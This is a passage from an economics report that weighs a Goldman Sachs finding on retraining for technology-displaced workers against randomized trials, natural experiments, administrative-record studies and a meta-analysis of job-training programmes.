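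Both surveys rely on people's memory of their training. Interviewers usually ask about training since the last interview. In the older survey, interviews were about a year apart until 1994 and about two years apart after that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *NLSY97 Round 11 OMB Justification* (2007) describes yearly interviews for the younger cohort, though interviewers later moved to every two years. People forget short courses and misremember dates. If a fifth of those recorded as untrained had taken a course, a true 10-point benefit would show up as 8 points. Forgetting therefore tends to make a real benefit look smaller, whereas counting employer training could make retraining seem to help when it doesn't.

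### How many retrained workers there may be

The Goldman sample includes more than 20,000 people, but the retraining result depends only on those who lost jobs in shrinking occupations, and mostly on the minority of them who trained.

None of the press accounts gives that number, so it can only be guessed roughly. The Labor Department survey that Lichtenberg cites counted 7.4 million displaced workers from 2023 through 2025, or about 1.5% of employed Americans a year. At that rate, 20,000 people followed for 25 years would have about 7,500 displacements. If one in ten of those came from the occupations that technology hit hardest, there would be 750, and if one in five of those workers retrained, there would be 150 retrained workers. The true number could easily be half or three times that. Many in the younger cohort have worked for less than 25 years, and the ten-year follow-up excludes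 recent layoffs.

With groups this small, chance alone can produce a sizeable gap. The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error. For a difference between two percentages it is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares unemployed again in the two groups and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. A 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error. The table assumes that 40% of retrained workers and 50% of the others became unemployed again, and that four workers did not retrain for every one who did.

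| Retrained workers | Others | Margin of error | Range around a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | ±15 points | −5 to 25 |
| 100 | 400 | ±11 points | −1 to 21 |
| 200 | 800 | ±8 points | 2 to 18 |
| 500 | 2,000 | ±5 points | 5 to 15 |

With 100 retrained workers, the data could not rule out a benefit of zero. With 200 they could, but the benefit might be anywhere from very small to very large. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of retrained workers, so raising the number of untrained workers from 800 to 8,000 would reduce the margin of error in the third row only from 7.6 points to 6.9.

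The wage result is even less certain, because pay growth over ten years varies so much from person to person. Suppose its standard deviation is 40 percentage points, so that about two thirds of workers fall within 40 points of the average. With 200 retrained workers and 800 others, the margin of error would be about 6 points, three times the 2-point effect. Distinguishing 2 points from zero would take about 1,900 retrained workers, probably far more than the study has. Unless pay growth varied much less than this, the extra wage growth could be due to chance.

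These margins can be wide even when a lottery decides who gets training, which removes selection. *A Python Library For Empirical Calibration* (2019) reanalyses data from one such trial, in which 185 people received training and 260 did not. The training raised annual earnings by $1,794 on average, with a 95% range from $479 to $3,110, so the upper end is more than six times the lower end.

Small samples can also exaggerate reported effects. If training actually reduced the risk by 5 points and the margin of error was 8, only estimates above 8 points would be statistically significant by the usual test. Economists who highlighted only significant results would always overstate the benefit. There is no evidence that Mei and Rindels chose their results this way, but a round and striking number from a small group deserves some caution.

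### What statistical controls can repair

The press accounts do not mention any controls or margins of error, so the 10-point difference could be a simple difference between averages or what remained after Mei and Rindels adjusted for age, schooling and many other factors.

In the example of 200 workers, controls would remove the false effect completely if the survey recorded who was low-risk. A researcher could then compare trainees with non-trainees at the same level of risk, and would find 30% for both low-risk groups and 50% for both high-risk groups. But if the researcher had only an imperfect sign of risk, such as schooling, and using it reduced the imbalance from 75 against 25 to 60 against 40, a false effect of 4 points would remain.

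Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, set out two conditions for controls to work. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, who trained must be as good as random. There must also be untrained people who resemble the trained ones, since otherwise the researcher is guessing how the trained people would have done without training. Researchers can check the second condition in the data, but they can't directly check the first, because the two groups may differ in ways that matter but that nobody recorded.

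Imbens and Xu return to a famous test of such methods by the economist Robert LaLonde in 1986. LaLonde had data from a trial of a 1970s programme that gave work training to people with very poor job prospects, so he knew roughly how much it had raised men's annual earnings, which was by $886. He then replaced the trial's untrained group with men from national surveys and applied the standard controls of the time. The estimates varied widely, and many suggested that the programme had done substantial harm. The men from the surveys had earned about $14,000 to $19,000 in 1975, compared with about $3,000 for the trainees.

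Methods have improved since then. When Imbens and Xu limited the comparison to similar people, various modern techniques gave similar answers. But the techniques could agree and still be wrong, since they may all miss the same unrecorded difference between the people who trained and those who didn't. So Imbens and Xu also used a placebo test, which looks for an "effect" on something that training could not have changed, such as earnings before the programme began. LaLonde's data generally failed the test, meaning that it found such an effect.

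Mei and Rindels could run the same kind of test by comparing how often the two groups were unemployed before technology displaced them. If the people who later retrained already had much less unemployment, selection would be the likelier explanation for much of the later gap. If the groups had similar histories, the case that retraining reduced unemployment would be much stronger. The data for this comparison exist because interviewers have followed most of these people since their teens or early twenties.

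The surveys also have good data for controlling for differences between people who retrained and people who didn't. Lombardi, van den Berg and Vikström (2024) used Swedish records to find which characteristics matter most when correcting for selection into training. Recent work history was important, especially the share of time spent employed, and so were personal background, region and when the person became unemployed. The National Longitudinal Surveys cover all of these, and most members of both youth cohorts also took an aptitude test when they were young.

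Badly chosen controls can distort the comparison. Adjusting for a worker's occupation after the course, for example, would hide some of the benefit of training, because training is supposed to help people get into better occupations. Even good controls may leave a lot of bias. Heckman, Ichimura and colleagues, in *Characterizing Selection Bias Using Experimental Data*, found that comparisons became much more reliable when both groups came from the same local labour market, answered the same questionnaire and had similar characteristics, but the remaining bias was still substantial compared with the effects of the programme they studied.

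### Reasons to take the result seriously

The two groups in the Goldman study are far more alike than the groups LaLonde compared. Both answered the same questionnaires, and everyone in them had lost a job in an occupation that technology was shrinking. A displaced typist who retrained may still differ in ambition or savings from one who did not, but LaLonde compared trainees with men who earned five times as much.

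The Goldman study's ten-year follow-up is another advantage. An evaluation that stops after a year can catch people who are still in class or have just started looking for work, and it can't show whether early gains last. Ten years is long enough for a course to affect employment and for any job losses in the new occupation to appear. A long follow-up doesn't remove selection, however, because workers who were healthier or better connected when they retrained may keep that advantage for the whole decade.

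The samples are national, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually good college or one city with plenty of vacancies. It reflects the courses, good and bad, that displaced workers took over several decades. That makes it more relevant to a worker choosing among ordinary courses than a result from a single model programme, provided that most of the training in the study was open to people without an employer's sponsorship.

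The proposed mechanism is also plausible. Mei and Rindels think retraining helped workers change occupation, and Humlum and colleagues found that courses in job skills did this for Danish workers. The Danish study dealt with selection much better than a simple comparison can, so it supports that step of the argument. It doesn't show whether the new occupations protected American workers from unemployment for ten years, or by how much.

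Some of the benefit is therefore probably real, especially since quick returns to work, unemployment before the course and forgotten training all make the measured gap too small. But voluntary enrolment and employer training could easily inflate the gap by more than this. Without evidence on either, 10 points is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate of what a course would do for a displaced worker.

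## Randomized trials of training for unemployed workers

Randomized trials avoid selection by choosing by lottery who can have the training. In the earlier example of 200 displaced workers, a useless course seemed to lower the risk of unemployment by 10 points because most enrollees were low-risk. If the 100 trainees had been picked by lottery, about 50 people in each group would have been low-risk. Both groups would have had a risk of about 40%, and the course would have shown no benefit. A lottery also tends to even out ambition, health and family money, even if nobody has measured them.

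### The effect of an offer and the effect of training

A lottery can determine who is offered training, but some people may decline the offer, and some who lose the lottery may find a course elsewhere. Researchers therefore compare everyone who was offered training with everyone who was not, whether or not they trained. Comparing only the people who took the course with those who lost the lottery would reintroduce selection bias, because people who accept an offer may differ from those who decline it.

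This comparison measures the effect of the offer, which is usually smaller than the effect of the training. If the offer matters only because it gets more people to train, then

effect of the offer = effect of training × difference in take-up,

where take-up is the share of each group that trains. The table assumes that training really does lower the risk of another spell of unemployment by 10 points, and that about 40% of people have another spell. The last column shows how many people each group must have before the margin of error is as small as the effect.

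| Take-up with the offer | Take-up without it | Measured effect of the offer | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10 points | 180 |
| 80% | 20% | 6 points | 510 |
| 50% | 34% | 1.6 points | 7,200 |
| 50% | 41% | 0.9 points | 23,000 |

Researchers can undo this dilution by dividing the effect of the offer by the difference in take-up between the two groups, but that multiplies the margin of error too. The result applies only to people who trained because of the offer. Someone determined enough to pay for a course would have trained in either group, so the trial can't measure what training did for that person. Most of the retrained workers in the Goldman study were probably like this. Training may have helped them more, or less, than it helps someone who enrols only when the government pays.

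### The national trial at US job centres

The take-up rates in the last two rows of the table come from a national trial commissioned by the US Department of Labor. The trial covered two programmes under the Workforce Investment Act, the 1998 law that the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act replaced. One programme served displaced workers, whom the law calls "dislocated", and the other served adults in general. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) report the final results in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, from the research firm Mathematica.

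The researchers drew the 28 local areas at random, so that the results would represent the whole country. From November 2011 to April 2013, staff at more than 200 job centres entered about 35,700 people into a lottery with three outcomes:

- The training group (88% of people) could use everything the programmes offered, including money for a course. This usually came as a voucher, worth about $3,500 on average.
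- The counselling group (6%) could have one-to-one help from an employment counsellor, skills assessments and workshops, but no money for training.
- The basic group (6%) could use the centre's computers and job listings, with a little help from staff.

These limits lasted 15 months, and anyone could still get training or advice elsewhere. The trial left out veterans and people in Trade Adjustment Assistance, a separate programme for workers who lose jobs to foreign trade.

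| | Training group | Counselling group | Basic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took any training within 30 months | 50% | 41% | 34% |
| Average hours of training | 392 | 302 | 271 |
| Earned a credential | 29% | 24% | 15% |
| Had a job in the tenth quarter | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Earnings over 30 months (survey) | $39,528 | $43,211 | $36,079 |
| Earnings over 36 months (federal records) | $46,509 | $47,960 | $44,664 |

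The people who could get money for training earned slightly less than the counselling group, by $3,684 in the survey and $1,451 in the federal employment records. Either gap could be due to chance. In the federal records, the gap arose mainly at the start, when more of the training group was in class. A typical trainee began a course about three months after the lottery and finished five months later.

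By the third year, federal records showed the training group earning $149 more a quarter, though this difference could also be due to chance. If it were real and lasted, it would make up for the early loss in about another two and a half years, so a three-year follow-up may have been too short. Mathematica considers a later gain unlikely, because most earlier studies that found gains for similar people found them within three years.

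The trial could not have detected a benefit as large as Goldman's, because the share of people who trained was only 9 points higher in the training group than in the counselling group. The federal records cover about 30,000 people in the training group and 2,000 in the counselling group, which gives a margin of error of about 2 points for the share in work. To produce a difference distinguishable from chance, training would have had to raise employment by more than 20 points among those who enrolled because of the offer. If most people who want a course can get one anyway, a trial of 34,000 people can be less informative about training than a trial of 400.

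The results for displaced workers are the most relevant here but the least certain. These workers resembled those in the Goldman Sachs study more than most trial participants do. The programme was mainly for people who had lost a job and were unlikely to return to their old occupation or industry, or whose workplace had closed or cut many jobs. More than half were 43 or older, and 72% had no more than a high-school education. Of those offered training, 54% took a course, compared with 43% of the counselling group.

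In the survey, displaced workers in the training group earned about $8,200 less over 30 months than those in the counselling group, while other adults lost less than $400. Displaced workers had earned more before, so they probably lost more pay while in class. But chance probably accounts for much of the estimate. If the whole $8,200 came from the extra 11% who trained, each of them would have lost about $75,000, nearly all of what a full-time job at their old average wage would have paid in that time. In the federal records, displaced workers in the training group earned more than those in the counselling group, $5,900 a quarter against $5,374, though that difference could also be chance. The trial therefore doesn't show whether training helped or hurt displaced workers.

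The most popular courses in this trial were in truck driving and health care, including nursing assistance and medical coding. About a fifth of trainees in the training group dropped out of a course and completed none, and only 41% of those who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it. The training and counselling groups worked in much the same occupations, most often as care aides, shop workers, clerks, drivers and workers who move goods. Few people seem to have moved into the more abstract work that Mei and Rindels think protects retrained workers.

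Counselling did better than training. The counselling group earned $7,133 (20%) more than the basic group according to the survey, and $3,296 (7%) more according to the federal records. On average, they had only 27 minutes more one-to-one help, though they also went to more workshops and took more assessments. The survey figure is surprisingly large for so little extra help, and the smaller one is easier to believe. Among displaced workers, however, the federal records show the counselling group earning about $400 less than the basic group in the twelfth quarter, though this too could be chance.

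### Displaced workers in Texas

An older trial, the Texas Worker Adjustment Demonstration, enrolled only displaced workers. It ran at three sites in Houston and El Paso in 1984 and 1985, during the first decade that the Goldman study covers, and offered job-search help and some limited training in job skills. Bloom (1990), in *Back to Work*, followed 2,192 people for a year and estimated the effects of being offered the program and of taking part in it.

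Women who took part earned $1,148 more over the year than they would have otherwise, a gain of 34%. The percentage is large partly because they would have earned only about $3,400 without the program. The gain shrank over time, but at the end of the year their weekly earnings were still 19% higher. Men gained $673, or 8%, nearly all of it soon after they joined.

The men's results suggest that the programme got them back to work sooner but not into better or safer jobs. If a man starts a job in March that he would otherwise have found in May, he earns more that year, but by the summer he is in the same job he would have had without help. The early effect also appears in unemployment benefits. Over the first 30 weeks, men who took part drew 13% less in benefits and women 19% less.

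Two of the sites spent about $700 to $1,100 per person. The third ran a more elaborate programme costing roughly $3,000 to $3,400, and its effect on men was about the same. For women at the two cheaper sites, earnings rose by more than the programme cost. For men there, the programme roughly broke even once Bloom counted the savings on unemployment benefits.

These figures are for the whole package, so they don't show how much the training added beyond the job-search help. They also cover only one year, which is too short to show a slow or lasting benefit.

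### Sectoral training

The largest gains in any of these trials came from sectoral training, which prepares people for specific jobs in one industry and is designed with employers in that industry. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four evaluations with 6,465 participants. Three of the evaluations followed people for five years or more.

| Programme | Participants | Training | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest gain |
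|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance | Low-income adults in New York, Ohio and Oklahoma | 2 to 32 weeks, in fields such as IT, health care and manufacturing | 14% | 12% in about year 6 |
| Project QUEST | Mostly Hispanic women in San Antonio | One to three years at a community college, for health care jobs | None (most still studying) | 15% in year 11 |
| Year Up | Adults aged 18 to 24 | Six months of classes and a six-month internship, often in IT or finance | 39% | 34% in year 5 |

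These are effects of the offer, so the effect on people who trained was probably larger. Dilution was also less of a problem than in the national trial. The offer raised the share of people getting any education or training by 21 to 27 percentage points at the four organizations that ran WorkAdvance, compared with 9 points at the federal job centres.

Per Scholas, a New York organization that trains people for IT jobs, raised participants' second-year earnings in two trials, by 35% for people who joined around 2004 and by 26% for those who joined around 2012 as part of WorkAdvance. Between the trials, it switched from teaching computer repair and refurbishment to teaching a wider range of IT skills. The later version cost about $4,500 more per person than the services the comparison group used, and it raised participants' earnings by almost $29,000 over five years.

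### Why some programmes succeeded

The gains came mostly from better-paid jobs. In the second and third years of WorkAdvance, the offer raised earnings by 13% but increased the number of quarters with any earnings by only 5%. The share of people working in the industry they had trained for rose from 21% to 45%, and at Per Scholas from 18% to 60%.

The effect on earnings depended on the industry people trained for. St. Nick's Alliance, another WorkAdvance organization, moved people into pest control and environmental clean-up, but their earnings hardly changed. Those industries paid about the same as the ones they would have worked in anyway. Per Scholas moved people into IT support and network administration, which paid far more.

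All the programmes screened applicants before the lottery, using reading and maths tests, interviews or drug tests, depending on the programme. This doesn't bias the results, because the people who lost the lottery had passed the same screens, but it limits whom the results apply to. A displaced worker who reads poorly or can't attend full time might not have got in, and Katz and colleagues leave open whether the programmes would work as well with looser entry rules.

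Links with employers help partly because staff who talk to local firms learn which skills are scarce and can vouch for applicants whom those firms would not normally consider. But job placement alone was probably not enough. Two of the WorkAdvance organizations at first tried to put about half of their participants into jobs before training them, then largely stopped because the results seemed poor. Gains were larger for people who joined later, when nearly everyone trained first, but the difference could be due to chance.

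The third ingredient is a credential that many employers recognize. A firm that pays to train a network technician may lose the technician to a competitor, so firms tend to provide too little training in skills that are useful elsewhere. An outside programme doesn't face this risk. At Per Scholas, the offer of training raised the share of people with a relevant credential from 8% to 54%. A transferable credential also helps displaced workers because it keeps its value if their new employer closes, though technology can still make the skill obsolete.

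Sectoral programmes have had mixed results. A manufacturing programme in Illinois raised second-year earnings by 28%, but three health care programmes produced no detectable earnings gains within three years. Being offered a place in them barely increased the amount of training people got, and the jobs they trained people for seem to have paid less than Project QUEST's. A health care programme at Pima Community College in Arizona led to many more credentials but had not raised earnings by the third year. That may be too early to judge, since Project QUEST's gains became clear only in the fourth year.

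The review by Katz and colleagues goes up to 2021. Several of the programmes in it were well established before their trials began, so they probably did better than a typical new programme would. The national trial is a better guide to ordinary public training because its areas were chosen at random.

### Which comparisons with Goldman are fair

None of these trials measured whether people became unemployed again within ten years. The table gives the closest result for each.

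| Study | Workers | Follow-up | Effect on employment or unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman | Displaced from shrinking occupations | 10 years | About 10 points less likely to become unemployed again |
| Federal job centres | Displaced workers and other job seekers | 3 years | 70% in work with the offer of training, 71% without |
| Texas | Displaced workers | 1 year | Unemployment benefits 13% lower for men, 19% for women |
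| WorkAdvance | Low-income adults | About 6 years | 5 points more in work in year 2, gone by years 5 and 6 |
| Project QUEST | Low-income adults, mostly women | 11 years | Little lasting effect |
| Year Up | Young adults | 5 years | 3 to 5 points more in work in year 2, gone in year 3 |

In the sectoral trials, training raised pay a lot and the gain lasted, but the effect on employment faded. The Goldman Sachs study found almost the reverse, with much less unemployment but only slightly better pay among workers who retrained.

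This may be partly because the long-term employment figures mostly count people as employed in any quarter in which they earned something. Someone who loses a job in mid-February and starts another in mid-April has earnings in both quarters, so the two months of unemployment don't appear. Sectoral training could have prevented many such spells without changing these figures.

The sectoral trials also enrolled mostly young or low-paid people, few of whom had lost a mid-career job to technology. More than three quarters of participants were Black or Hispanic, and most had no college degree. In WorkAdvance, people who were not offered the program earned about $14,600 a year in the second and third years, so a gain of about $2,000 was 13% of their pay. For someone displaced from a $60,000 job, the same amount would be about 3%. Many participants would have found some work anyway and needed a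 way into a better-paid industry, whereas displaced workers have often already had a well-paid job and need to find another that lasts.

Gains of 12% to 34% are therefore not a fair forecast for displaced workers, and they do not show that Goldman's estimate for pay is too low. They are evidence against the claim that training never raises pay for long. Project QUEST is the most useful case because it lasted as long as the Goldman study and a lottery decided who got in. Its participants were still earning 15% more in the eleventh year, but most had spent one to three years in full-time education with a good deal of support, which few displaced workers with a mortgage could manage.

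Of these trials, the national one is closest to the Goldman Sachs study in the type of worker and the type of course. Its results give good reason to expect lower earnings while people are in class and no reason to expect a quick gain afterwards. They can't show whether training lowers the risk of unemployment over ten years, because the trial ended after three years and the groups differed so little in how much they trained. The Texas trial is comparable to the study in the type of worker and the period, but only for the first year after a layoff.

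## Natural experiments and administrative records

Existing government records can cover much longer periods than most trials. US employers report every worker's pay to the state each quarter because unemployment insurance depends on it. Researchers can link those reports to college transcripts or a training programme's files and follow hundreds of thousands of people from years before a layoff until long after it.

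Administrative records cover many people, which shrinks the margins of error, and they don't depend on people remembering a course they took two years ago. But the records don't show whether someone with no recorded wages in a quarter was looking for work, had retired, was self-employed or had moved to a state outside the data. Most of these studies therefore measure time in work rather than unemployment.

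Administrative records don't remove selection bias, because a transcript shows that a laid-off machinist enrolled but not how keen the machinist was to find work. Some researchers deal with this by finding a natural experiment, in which rules or officials happen to decide almost at random who gets training.

### Strict and lenient investigators

One such accident occurred in Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for workers hurt by imports. It paid for up to three years of training, typically about $7,500 a year, and gave trainees about $15,000 a year in extended unemployment benefits. Like the workers displaced by technology in the Goldman study, its participants often came from shrinking lines of work.

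Workers qualified for the programme as a group. The employer, a union, a state job centre or at least three workers filed a petition, and an investigator at the Department of Labor in Washington decided whether imports or production moving abroad had caused the layoffs. If the investigator approved the petition, everyone laid off from that plant within about three years could use the programme. Some investigators approved far more petitions than others, so workers from two similar plants could get different decisions.

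Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used these differences to estimate the effect of approval. Suppose a lenient investigator approves 70% of petitions and a strict one 50%, and workers from the lenient investigator's plants later earn $1,000 a year more on average. If the plants were otherwise alike, the earnings gap must come from the extra 20 percentage points of approvals. Approval therefore raised earnings by $1,000 ÷ 0.2, or $5,000 a year, for the workers who qualified because of the investigator. Researchers use the same division to correct for low take-up in randomized trials.

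The department assigned cases mainly to investigators who had room for them, but it also considered their experience with a company or industry, so assignment was not entirely random. Hyman therefore compared plants within narrow industries and adjusted for investigators' experience. After these adjustments, an investigator's approval rate in other cases had almost no relation to the workers' earlier circumstances. In the kind of placebo test that LaLonde's data failed, the estimated "effect" of approval on workers' pay before the layoff was close to zero.

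### A gain that faded

Hyman had pay records for about 300,000 displaced workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia, from 1990 to 2011. Workers who retrained gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while training. After ten years, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain.

About two thirds of the gain came from working more, and the rest from higher wages. Approved workers were employed for an extra 0.64 quarters a year, or nearly two months.

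The yearly gain was largest soon after training and disappeared by the tenth year. It did not fade in states where trainees spent more weeks than usual in training. Hyman concludes that short courses taught skills that employers wanted at the time but soon became obsolete. This is plausible given the occupations people most often trained for in the early 2000s: computer operator, office clerk, transcribing-machine operator, medical assistant and nursing aide. The first three are the kind of work that Goldman's technology-displaced workers had lost. Still, the comparison between states isn't a natural experiment, and states that fund longer courses may differ in other ways.

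Workers laid off in counties with high unemployment gained almost twice as much as those in other counties. Approval made them 28 percentage points more likely to change industry and 20 points more likely to move to another local labour market. So the programme moved people out of declining lines of work, as Mei and Rindels think retraining does, though Hyman's records don't show whether the new jobs were more abstract.

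The direction of Hyman's result is more believable than its size. The $50,000 gain is an average over everyone eligible, and Hyman cites an estimate that only 25% to 45% of eligible workers took part. If the others gained nothing, participants must have gained an average of $110,000 to $200,000 each over the decade, though they had earned only about $27,000 a year before the layoff. Take-up may have been higher in Hyman's sample, which left out better-paid workers because they were unlikely to train, and that would make the gain per participant smaller.

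The estimate also applies only to borderline petitions, since an investigator's leniency makes no difference when it is clear whether imports closed a plant. Hyman notes that some of these borderline workers may have lost their jobs partly to automation. That makes the result harder to apply to trade policy but more relevant to Goldman's question.

### Lock-in and the evaluation that found losses

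An official evaluation had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion six years earlier. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) summarizes its results. The researchers couldn't assign help by lottery because the law entitled every eligible worker to it. Instead, they matched participants from plants approved in the year to October 2006 with people who had claimed unemployment benefits but weren't eligible for the programme. The two groups were similar in age, schooling, health, previous pay, time in the lost job and local area.

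Nearly 66% of participants got some training, compared with 27% of the matched group, and participants spent about eight times as many weeks in education. For the first two years they worked and earned much less.

Much of that early loss comes from lock-in. A student in class all day has little time to apply for jobs, and many benefit systems don't require trainees to look for work. Lock-in was unusually strong here because participants stayed in the programme for 80 weeks on average and because most of the extended benefits were available only to people in full-time training.

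By the fourth year after the job loss, participants had more or less caught up. How far depends on whom they are compared with.

| Fourth year after job loss | Against all benefit claimants | Against claimants who used up their benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' earnings | About $3,300 lower | About the same |
| Participants' weeks in work | About the same | About three more |
| Share of trainees in work, final quarter | About the same | 11.3 points higher |

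Both comparisons are imperfect. Most participants had used up their ordinary benefits, while the full group of claimants includes many who found work within weeks and probably had better prospects from the start. Limiting the comparison to people who also used up their benefits removes those quick successes, but it overcorrects. Some participants would have found work sooner had they not enrolled, yet they are compared only with people who did not find work before their benefits ran out. D'Amico and Schochet treat the two sets of results as lower and upper limits.

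People who took the income support without the training did worst and were still behind in the fourth year. Older participants were also still behind, while younger ones had caught up by the middle of the third year. In the fourth year, 37% of employed trainees were working in the occupation they had trained for.

The evaluation's shorter follow-up can't be the main reason its results differ from Hyman's, because the gains Hyman found were largest soon after training, when the evaluation still showed losses or no effect.

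The recession explains more. About half the trainees in the evaluation finished their courses after it began and had to look for work in the worst labour market since the 1930s. Many people in the matched group had gone back to work before the recession started. Hyman's records cover two decades, and times were better for most of that period.

Selection probably matters as well. When Hyman simply compared approved with denied workers, the approved ones earned $964 a year less after training, but with the natural experiment they earned $10,256 a year more. (Nine years at that rate would come to over $90,000, well above the ten-year total of $50,000. Much of the gap is probably because the yearly figure leaves out people after their last recorded job, while the ten-year total counts them as earning nothing.) Humlum and colleagues found the same reversal in Denmark. A matched claimant may have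 had the same age, pay and schooling as a participant but come from a healthier industry, and in the Goldman study that difference alone was associated with 5 points less earnings growth over ten years.

The programme therefore probably did more good than the evaluation found, and less than Hyman's $50,000 suggests.

It is less clear whether the programme was worth the money. D'Amico and Schochet put its net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, not counting any value it had in making free trade politically easier. For participants to gain overall, they would have had to earn at least $757 to $2,124 a year more than the matched workers from the fifth year until retirement. The gain Hyman found disappeared by year ten, so it would have been too short. Hyman still estimates a return to society of 0% to 9.1% a year, because the early gains were so large.

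### Which college courses paid

Trade Adjustment Assistance combined training with income support, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the courses. In *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (2002), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, who also estimated displaced workers' losses in Pennsylvania at 25% a year, studied courses directly. They linked pay records to college transcripts for about 97,000 people in Washington State who lost jobs between 1990 and 1994 after holding them for at least three years. About 16,000 had earned some community college credits by 1996, mostly at their own expense, as many of the retrained workers in the Goldman study presumably did.

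| Long-term earnings gain from one academic year of study | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All courses | 9% | 13% |
| Technical vocational courses, maths and science | 14% | 29% |
| Other courses | Very low, possibly zero | Very low, possibly zero |

The technical group includes health care, software and trades such as air-conditioner repair. The other group includes business, sales, humanities, basic skills and English as a second language. Men took more than half of their credits in technical subjects, while women took about a third. As a result, many of the women were studying subjects that did little or nothing to raise their earnings.

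The typical student completed about 30 credits, two thirds of an academic year. At the average rates, that would raise earnings by 6% for men and nearly 9% for women. About a third of the gain from technical courses came from higher hourly wages and the rest from more hours of work, almost the same split as Hyman found.

Without a natural experiment, Jacobson and colleagues compared each worker's pay after college with the same worker's earlier pay, which removes any difference between people that stays constant, such as general ability. Nearly all studies of two-year colleges do this, according to Dynarski, Jacob and Kreisman (2018), in *How important are fixed effects and time trends in estimating returns*. This comparison wasn't enough in Washington, because the pay of people who went on to earn many credits was already growing more slowly before they enrolled. Jacobson and colleagues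 therefore also allowed each worker's pay to follow its own trend, which raised the estimated benefit of college.

Jacobson and colleagues also found some of the clearest evidence of selection in this literature. In some of their calculations, people who earned a single credit did noticeably better afterwards than people who earned none, and the first credit appeared to be worth many times as much as each later one. One credit is a forty-fifth of a year's study, too little to have taught anyone enough to explain the gain. Jacobson and colleagues therefore attributed most of the gain to differences between people who enrol and people who don't, and based their estimates on the credits after the first.

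Unless Mei and Rindels adjusted for it, their 10 points would include whatever advantage the Washington students had just by turning up.

Even retraining with a good return leaves most of the lost earnings unrecovered. If a layoff cuts someone's pay from $100 to $75, a full year of college raises it to about $82 for a man and $85 for a woman. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan point out in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* that fully offsetting losses this large would take comparably large investments in skills.

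### Automation and training in Austria

Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer (2021) come closest to Goldman's question. In *Automation, Unemployment, and the Role of Labor Market Training*, they studied whether public training in Austria helps unemployed people whose old jobs were easy to automate. The figures below are from their longer working paper, *Automation, Offshoring, and the Role of Public Policies* (2019), and may differ slightly from the published ones.

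They drew 30,000 men and 30,000 women from Austrian social security records and examined their periods of unemployment between 2000 and 2013. They measured how easily computers could take over each person's old occupation with an index used by many economists,

ln[routine ÷ (manual × abstract)],

where each word stands for how much of that kind of task the occupation involves. The index rises as routine tasks become more important and falls as manual or abstract tasks do.

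Workers from routine jobs took longer to find work. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, roughly the difference between a construction worker and a customer service clerk, lowered the rate at which unemployed men found jobs by 8% in 2000 and 16% in 2014. For women, it lowered the rate by about 15% throughout.

Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer used timing to separate the effect of training from the effect of being a good candidate. A good candidate tends to find work quickly from the first day of unemployment. If people's chances of finding work jump only once a course begins, whether in the second month or the eighth, the course is the more likely cause. Most people in the data were unemployed several times, so the researchers could also account for lasting differences between people.

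The method assumes that people don't know in advance exactly when a course will start. Someone who expects to start one next month may stop applying for jobs, which would make the later jump look too big. Austrian caseworkers assign courses at short notice and can cut the benefits of people who refuse work, so the problem may be small.

Training raised men's job-finding rate by about 75%, and women's by more. Because many people waited a long time for a course, the average reduction in unemployment was only about 15%. The reduction was larger for people from more routine jobs, at 19.5% for men and 21% for women in 2000, but this advantage shrank in later years. For men, it shrank because the courses became less effective for workers from routine jobs and because caseworkers gave those workers less priority than before. For women, nearly all of the decline came from the change in priority.

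These figures leave out lock-in because Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer excluded time spent on a course when they measured how long people were unemployed. The average course lasted about three months, while a 15% reduction is about eight weeks for someone who would otherwise have been unemployed for a year. Total time without a job may therefore not have fallen.

The jobs trained workers found were slightly worse. Their starting wages were lower than they would have been without training, and trained women left or lost their new jobs at a rate about 11% higher. For men, the increase was smaller and could be due to chance. Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer think caseworkers cared more about getting people back to work quickly than about which jobs they got.

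Another of their results is hard to reconcile with Goldman's account of scarring. People from routine occupations who found work had higher pay and more stable jobs than other unemployed workers with similar recorded characteristics, whereas Mei and Rindels found a pay cut of more than 3%. This may be because automation left fewer routine jobs but made the remaining ones more productive, and only the more skilled workers got them.

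### What 207 studies found on average

A single country's programme can be unusually good or bad. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) pooled 857 estimates from 207 studies of help for unemployed people. About half the estimates were for training, and about half the studies came from German-speaking or Nordic countries. The table gives the average effect on the share of people in work, in percentage points.

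| Time since the programme ended | Training | Job-search help |
|---|---|---|
| Up to one year | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| One to two years | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| More than two years | 6.7 | 1.1 |

Training has little effect at first and a larger one later, while help with job search has a small effect throughout. When Card and colleagues followed the same programmes over time, the effect of training grew between the first and second periods and then levelled off, so the growth isn't just a result of different studies measuring different periods.

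These averages cover only the period after the programme ends, so they too leave out the time in class. If a year-long course keeps half its students out of jobs they would otherwise have had, students lose an average of 26 weeks of work. A gain of 6.7 points adds about three and a half weeks of work a year, so students would need more than seven years to make up the lost time, unless the course also raised their pay.

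The effects also varied widely around these averages. Only 35% of short-run estimates for training were positive and statistically significant, compared with 67% of estimates after two years. Gains tended to be larger for women and the long-term unemployed, and smaller for older workers.

Programmes appeared to work best for people who enrolled in a downturn and finished in a recovery. The trainees in the Trade Adjustment Assistance evaluation enrolled in better times and finished in a downturn, which further suggests that bad timing explains some of their losses. Timing would also matter to people who lose jobs to AI in a recession, when Goldman found technology-displaced workers to be worst off. They would lose less by training during the worst of the recession, since fewer jobs would be available.

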